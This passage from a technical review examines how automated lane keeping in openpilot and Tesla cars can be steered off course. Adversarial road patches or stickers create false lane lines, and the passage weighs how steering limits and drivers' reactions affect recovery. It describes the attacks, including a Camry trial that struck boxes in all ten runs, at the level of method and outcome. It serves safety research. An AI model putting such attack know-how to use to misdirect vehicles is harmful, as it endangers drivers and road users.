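To recover from an attack, a driver has to notice the error, overpower the motor and steer back without overcorrecting. A torque limit guarantees only that the driver can overpower the motor. An engineer can verify this before the car is sold by measuring the force needed at the steering wheel rim, which UN Regulation No. 79 limits to 50 newtons. In the Phoenix cars, a small steering input was enough to overpower the motor, and in the Ingolstadt simulator, automatic steering gave way once the driver had turned the wheel by 5°.

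A limit on steering torque or lateral acceleration slows the drift, which gives the driver longer to notice it but also makes it less conspicuous. In a dissertation on how drivers recognise automation errors, Spiessl found that feedback through the steering wheel helps them, and identified slow drifting out of the lane as particularly hard to recognise. Tasks that required active engagement had the largest effect on how well drivers recognised errors and responded. To help drivers notice errors, Spiessl developed a display of the path the car is about to take, which the driver can compare with the road. During a misdirection attack, such a display would help only if it showed where the wheels were taking the car and did not rely on the false lane lines.

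The earlier formula treats reaction time as independent of the attack's strength, so it ignores any extra time drivers need to notice a weaker drift. If a drift at the 2.5-second limit of 0.22 m/s² takes an extra second to notice, the limit would have to fall to about 0.12 m/s², and a drift that weak might take even longer to notice. Tightening the limit therefore probably gives drivers less additional time than the formula predicts. None of the experiments here varied the strength of the fault, so we can't estimate the difference from them.

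Drivers also pay less attention when partial automation is on, and take their hands off the wheel more often as they get used to it, according to research reviewed in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*. In Phoenix, 8 of the 18 drivers said afterwards that the system was responsible for the driving. All 8 still grabbed the wheel quickly when the car drifted, so an attentive driver can respond quickly even while wrongly believing that the system is responsible.

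Of these abilities, steering back is the hardest to ensure through design. Some of the Phoenix drivers reacted so strongly that the safety driver had to help stabilise the car. Witt and colleagues also write that no driver swerved or lost control, but the experiment can't show what would have happened without that help.

In the Ingolstadt simulator, drivers turned the wheel by 90° on average to get back into their lane. Their time and distance in the oncoming lane imply a speed of roughly 76 km/h. At that speed, on a car with the RAV4's steering geometry, the simple formula gives a lateral acceleration of more than 15 m/s² for a 90° wheel angle, which is more than ordinary tyres can supply. The drivers held the angle only briefly, so the car would not have responded fully, but a similar movement on a wet road could start a skid.

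A driver has to end even a moderate correction at the right moment. If the car is drifting at 1 m/s and the driver steers back with a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s², the drift ends after 0.2 seconds. A driver who holds the correction for 0.4 seconds sends the car back at 1 m/s, fast enough to go from one edge of a highway lane to the other in about 1.5 seconds. A lower steering limit helps because it leaves the driver less sideways speed to undo.

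A small maximum torque also reduces the jolt when lane keeping switches off. If the motor pushes left with the equivalent of 4 Nm at the wheel and the driver pushes right with 6 Nm, the net torque is 2 Nm to the right. If lane keeping then switches off at once, the driver is suddenly steering right with the full 6 Nm and can easily overshoot. The production version of BMW's system therefore fades out its torque slowly. During an attack, this fading keeps the false steering active a little longer, but a small maximum torque makes that delay less serious too.

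In steer-by-wire, no mechanical link connects the steering wheel to the road wheels. Hogema and Wewerinke (2010) point out that the consequence of a steer-by-wire failure depends on the driver's response as well as on the vehicle. Their mathematical model of that response matched the behaviour of people in a driving simulator fairly well. Attack simulations could use such a model instead of the fixed reaction delay to estimate how often a driver who reacts in time still steers too far.

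## Tests and records from real cars

Sato and colleagues also tested their attack on a real car, a 2019 Toyota Camry running openpilot. The test included the car's steering motor, its tyres and Toyota's own limits, which their simulations had to approximate or leave out.

### Ten runs into cardboard boxes

Sato and colleagues used a quiet dead-end road with a double yellow line and placed cardboard boxes just outside the car's lane. They drove at about 28 mph (45 km/h), the lowest speed at which openpilot would engage on this Camry. openpilot handled the steering, cruise control and lane departure warning, while Toyota's forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking stayed on.

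The experimenters recorded the output of openpilot's lane-detection network during a simulated patch attack at the same speed. They then ran the test with no patch on the road, using a modified openpilot that took this recording instead of the network's live output. A diagram in Sato and colleagues' conference slides shows that the later stages, which calculate the steering angle and send the commands, kept working as usual.

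The car hit the boxes in all 10 attack runs, five times with its front and five times with its side. In 10 runs without the attack, it never touched them. Ten collisions in 10 runs would be unlikely if the true collision rate were below about 74 per cent.

The lane departure warning never sounded because it relies on the same lane detection as the steering. The forward collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. There were also five front collisions, but Sato and colleagues do not say whether they happened in the same runs. Automatic braking never activated. According to the Camry's manual, it activates only when a collision is extremely likely.

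The braking result is weak evidence about collisions with real obstacles. Cardboard reflects radar poorly, and Sato and colleagues acknowledge in their workshop paper that their boxes were smaller than the objects in comparable tests. A car that scrapes a box with its side may also have had nothing directly ahead to brake for.

At 28 mph, the car covers less than 6 m in the 0.46-second warning time. Sato and colleagues compare this with the 2.5-second reaction time they use and conclude that the warning comes far too late. It does, but a driver could have responded to the swerve itself, which began before the warning. The drivers in Phoenix responded to an unannounced drift within 0.42 to 1.44 seconds.

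### Which limits the Camry obeyed

The published account of the trial does not mention the panda or the EPS, but both were very probably enforcing their limits. openpilot sends steering commands to the car through the panda, and Sato and colleagues describe changing only the code that supplies the lane-detection result, not the panda's firmware or Toyota's. They also state that openpilot's own software limited the change in steering angle to 0.25° every 10 milliseconds.

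Sato and colleagues do not report torque, steering angle or lateral acceleration for the runs, so their account does not show whether the torque reached its maximum. The car probably did not need full torque to reach the boxes. When they presented the results in February 2021, openpilot's older Toyota rule still required at least 1.5 seconds to go from zero to full torque. If full torque gives 3 m/s², a car that starts straight moves 1.1 m sideways in those 1.5 seconds, and boxes just outside the lane would usually be closer than that.

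The limit of 0.25° per step gives a similar result. With the RAV4's steering geometry, it allows a lateral jerk of about 1.5 m/s³ at 28 mph. The car would need two seconds to reach a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s², and by then it would have moved 2 m sideways. In this trial, only the limits on how fast the steering builds up could have delayed the collision, because the caps on maximum torque and lateral acceleration would have taken effect too late.

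The account mentions no attempt by the driver to intervene. The driver presumably let the car hit the boxes, because the experimenters wanted to see whether its other safety features would prevent a crash. The trial therefore confirms that a real car can leave its lane within its steering limits when nobody intervenes, but it does not test whether a driver could have recovered from the attack.

The earlier formulas give a rough estimate of how quickly a driver would have to respond. At a jerk of 1.5 to 2 m/s³, a driver who steers back at 3 m/s² would have about 0.8 to 0.9 seconds to respond in a narrow local lane, or 1.1 to 1.3 seconds in a highway lane. Many attentive drivers could respond in time in the highway lane, and some could in the local lane. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds would be too late in both.

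The recording also removed the feedback between the car's turning and the camera's view. In the Camry, the false lane lines followed the simulated car's path, regardless of how far the real car had moved. Sato and colleagues' simulations suggest that a patch tolerates position errors of about a metre, so the missing feedback may not have changed the outcome. They acknowledge they never drove a real car over a real patch, because they had no private test track and could not engage openpilot at a safer speed.

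Real steering can also respond slowly and unevenly. In *DrivingBench* (2026), a project in which AI models drove a Toyota Corolla through openpilot, the wheel took a median of 1.9 seconds to complete 90 per cent of a steering change while the car was rolling. With an earlier version of the project's controller, the car turned in more slowly to the left than to the right. These measurements show that a car may need much longer to turn its wheels than one would calculate from the command limits alone. However, they come from creeping speeds, at which tyres resist turning more, so they do not give the Camry's response at 28 mph.

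### Why 28 mph is not a gentle test

A lateral acceleration limit allows much tighter turns at low speed. At 3 m/s², the tightest turn a car can make has a radius of 52 m at 45 km/h and 280 m at 104 km/h. The table compares the two speeds when a car with a constant lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² has moved 1 m sideways. The steering angles are based on the RAV4's geometry and ignore tyre slip.

| | 45 km/h | 104 km/h |
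|---|---|---|
| Time to move 1 m sideways | 0.82 s | 0.82 s |
| Road covered in that time | 10 m | 24 m |
| Car's angle to the lane | 11° | 5° |
| Steering wheel angle for 3 m/s² | 49° | 9° |
| Further sideways drift if the driver straightens the wheels and brakes at 8 m/s² | 1.9 m | 4.4 m |

The slower car leaves its lane just as soon as the faster one, and at more than twice the angle. It is therefore more likely to hit a roadside object head-on, though with much less energy. Its driver can also stop in about 10 m, compared with more than 50 m for the faster car.

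At low speed, an attack that needs only a moderate steering angle can stay within the lateral acceleration limit. The printed patch on the scale-model road made openpilot request about 24° of steering. That would produce roughly 1.5 m/s² at 45 km/h, half the ISO limit, but would far exceed the limit at 104 km/h. The Camry result therefore does not show that the same false lane lines would have the same effect at motorway speed.

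### False lane lines on a Tesla

Factory systems are harder to study because their makers keep the code secret. In 2019, researchers at Tencent's Keen Lab used white stickers to make Tesla's Autopilot follow a false lane line. According to Sato and colleagues, the stickers were placed in a straight row less than 5 m long on a stretch of road without lane lines.

This test used physical markings and a car maker's own lane keeping, unlike the Camry trial. Tesla's steering limits did not stop the car from following the false line. But the missing lane lines made the attack easier. When Sato and colleagues simulated a painted white line in a properly marked lane, a 12 m line worked in only 2.5 per cent of scenarios.

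If the Tesla was going 45 km/h, the stickers must have affected its steering mainly while they were still ahead of it. At that speed, a car passes over the 5 m stretch with the stickers in 0.4 seconds. Even at the steady jerk limit of 5 m/s³, it would move only about 5 cm sideways in that time. A false line can affect steering as soon as the camera detects it, so the marked length alone is a poor guide to how long an attack lasts.

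By July 2021, Sato and colleagues had reported their attack to 13 companies that develop lane keeping, and 10 had replied and begun to investigate. They had also checked manuals from 11 companies, and none listed dirty roads or road patches among the conditions the system could not handle. Reading the manual would therefore have given a driver no particular reason to take over on seeing a patch.

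### Bends that exceed the steering limit

Recordings of ordinary driving show how factory systems behave near their limits without an attacker. *OpenLKA* (Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public collection, which contains 389.1 hours of driving in 62 car models. Three professional drivers recorded 323 of those hours in rental cars around Tampa, Florida, and volunteers in comma.ai's user community recorded the rest. A comma device on the windscreen filmed the road and logged the messages on the car's data network without sending any commands. At the same time, openpilot's vision model estimated the car's position in its lane.

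A companion paper, *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Alhuraish et al., 2025), examined the failures. On nearly straight roads with clear markings, cars stayed within about 0.2 m of the lane centre. In one sharp left-hand bend, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 ran 1.2 m wide to the right, well past the highway margin of 0.735 m. Its lateral acceleration rose as it turned in, but not enough to follow the road as the curve tightened.

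Wang and colleagues suggest that a safety limit set by the maker, on torque or steering rate, kept the car from turning sharply enough for the bend. They infer this from the recorded signals, not from Hyundai's specifications. If they are right, the shortfall in lateral acceleration could have been small, since a car that gets 0.5 m/s² less than the bend requires drifts 1.2 m in 2.2 seconds.

Across many bends, Wang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the car's offset from the lane centre:

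offset in metres = 0.214 − 8.327 × κ,

where κ is the curvature of the road, or one divided by its radius in metres. They interpret the negative slope as a drift towards the outside of the bend. Curvature accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the offset. The effect is small, however. In a bend of 100 m radius it shifts the car by only 8 cm, and for it to explain the Ioniq's 1.2 m, the bend would need a radius of about 7 m, close to the tightest circle a car can drive. The Ioniq's failure was evidently not an extreme case of the usual drift. A steering limit that the car had suddenly reached would explain it better, although late detection of the bend could look much the same.

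A car that tends to run even slightly wide has less room during an attack on the outside of a bend, where the danger is greatest. In the earlier example, an attack steers outwards at 3 m/s² in a bend that requires 2 m/s², and a centred car crosses the highway line after 0.54 seconds. A car that starts 0.2 m towards the outside crosses it after 0.46 seconds.

Wang and colleagues also derive how fast the torque must change on entry to a bend. At constant speed and with a constant sideways slope,

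rate of torque change = K × v³ × (change in curvature per metre of road),

where K is the torque needed for each m/s² of lateral acceleration. Dividing by K gives the lateral jerk. If a road goes from straight to a 300 m radius over 60 m, a car needs 0.4 m/s³ at 72 km/h and 1.5 m/s³ at 108 km/h. If it does so over 30 m, the faster car needs 3 m/s³. On a Toyota whose full torque gives 3 m/s², openpilot's older limit allowed 2 m/s³, which would have been too slow for the shorter transition. The newer one allows 3 m/s³, which is just enough.

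This is why engineers can't just cut the rate limit until every attack is recoverable. Wang and colleagues also recommend changing the roads, with longer transitions into bends and lower speed limits where the transition is short. On such roads, makers could set tighter steering limits and their cars could still follow the bends. Wang and colleagues do not propose tighter limits, though, and makers couldn't count on every road being changed.

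Using a statistical model trained on the failures, they estimate that the risk of drifting rises markedly in bends with a radius below about 167 m, and that lane keeping becomes less reliable above 60.7 mph (98 km/h). A bend of 167 m radius requires 3 m/s² at 80 km/h but only 1.7 m/s² at 60 km/h, so the threshold can't be used to calculate how much lateral acceleration the cars could produce without knowing the speeds at which they failed. Both papers judge performance mainly by position in the lane and by whether the system switched off, and neither includes a table of maximum torques. Others could use the logged signals to calculate the lateral acceleration that each car model reaches, which would be a better basis for attack simulations than an assumed 3 m/s².

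### When real markings mislead a car

According to Wang and colleagues, worn markings, poor contrast and other camera visibility problems account for more than 60 per cent of the recorded cases in which lane keeping switched off.

One recording shows something close to a naturally occurring misdirection attack. A car's camera could hardly distinguish the white lane markings from the pale pavement. The car drifted 0.4 m right and then 0.8 m left, just as a large truck was passing on the left. Wang and colleagues judge that there would have been a serious accident if the driver had not taken over.

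Here the driver recovered from a camera error on a car with its factory limits in place, and none of the attack tests includes such a recovery. But the driver did not stop the drift until the car had used up about the whole margin of a highway lane. Wang and colleagues do not say how long the drift lasted or when the driver first reacted. This is also a single case, and most of the recorded hours come from professional drivers testing lane keeping on difficult roads, who were probably readier to intervene than a commuter would be.

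How a system combines the two lane lines can matter before any steering limit applies. At a merge, where the right-hand line moved away, the Ioniq 5 drifted 0.4 m and its lane keeping later switched off. A Ford Mustang Mach-E stayed centred where a lane split off. Wang and colleagues suspect that Ford's software follows whichever line remains unchanged. If so, an attacker might have to bend both lines to mislead it. The two cars were on different stretches of road, so the comparison is only suggestive.

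Drivers often get no warning when the car's camera has trouble detecting lane lines. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 11 hours of difficult driving from OpenLKA in 13 models made by Toyota, Hyundai and Honda. It compared the lane symbol on the dashboard with openpilot's confidence in the same lane lines. In half of the periods when openpilot's confidence stayed low for at least two seconds, the dashboard never showed that the car had lost the lane. The share was 50 per cent for Toyota, 54 for Hyundai and 10 for Honda, though Honda's figure comes from a single model.

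The missing warnings coincided with less steady driving. Yang and colleagues looked at moments when openpilot's confidence was low, the dashboard still showed a detected lane and the driver was applying little torque. Over the next three seconds, the car's position in the lane varied about 60 per cent more than it did when both systems detected the lane clearly. They adjusted for speed, car model and the steering the road required. Poor markings could make a car wander whatever the dashboard showed, so the comparison doesn't prove that a warning would have helped.

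The display would probably be even less useful during a misdirection attack. Jiao and colleagues found that openpilot's confidence fell near a patch, but a factory display might not show such a drop. If an attacker produced clear false lines, the dashboard could correctly show that the car had detected lane lines while the car steered by the wrong ones.

In the same recordings, drivers of the Toyotas applied a median torque of 30 units while lane keeping was steering, compared with 135 when they steered themselves. The low reading could come from a light grip, which is enough to feel the wheel turn, or from hands resting in the lap, in which case the driver needs extra time to reach the wheel.

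### What records of takeovers reveal

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected a larger dataset of drivers taking back control. It has 16,446 clips from 364 drivers, each covering the 10 seconds before and after the assistance switched off. Factory systems were in control in about two thirds of the clips and openpilot in the rest. They then removed turns, lane changes and planned stops, which left 6,206 takeovers during ordinary lane keeping or car following.

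In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off. This is encouraging evidence that people intervene on their own initiative, as they would probably have to during a misdirection attack, which is unlikely to trigger a takeover request from the car. Most laboratory studies of takeovers measure the reaction to such a request.

The danger often continued after the driver took over. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was closing on a vehicle ahead as the assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the assistance switched off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the assistance had switched off. A steering correction should take effect faster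 than braking, but in a lane departure, too, the driver regains control before stopping the dangerous motion. A test that counts an attack as defeated when the driver touches the wheel would therefore overstate the driver's success.

The clips include steering torque and the car's position in the lane, so researchers could use them to measure how far cars drift before drivers steer back, but Wang and Zhou concentrate on braking. Even a full analysis of steering would leave out the drivers who matter most in an attack, because every clip centres on the moment when the assistance switched off. If a car drifted over a line and back while its driver looked at a phone, and lane keeping stayed on throughout, the dataset would contain no clip of it.
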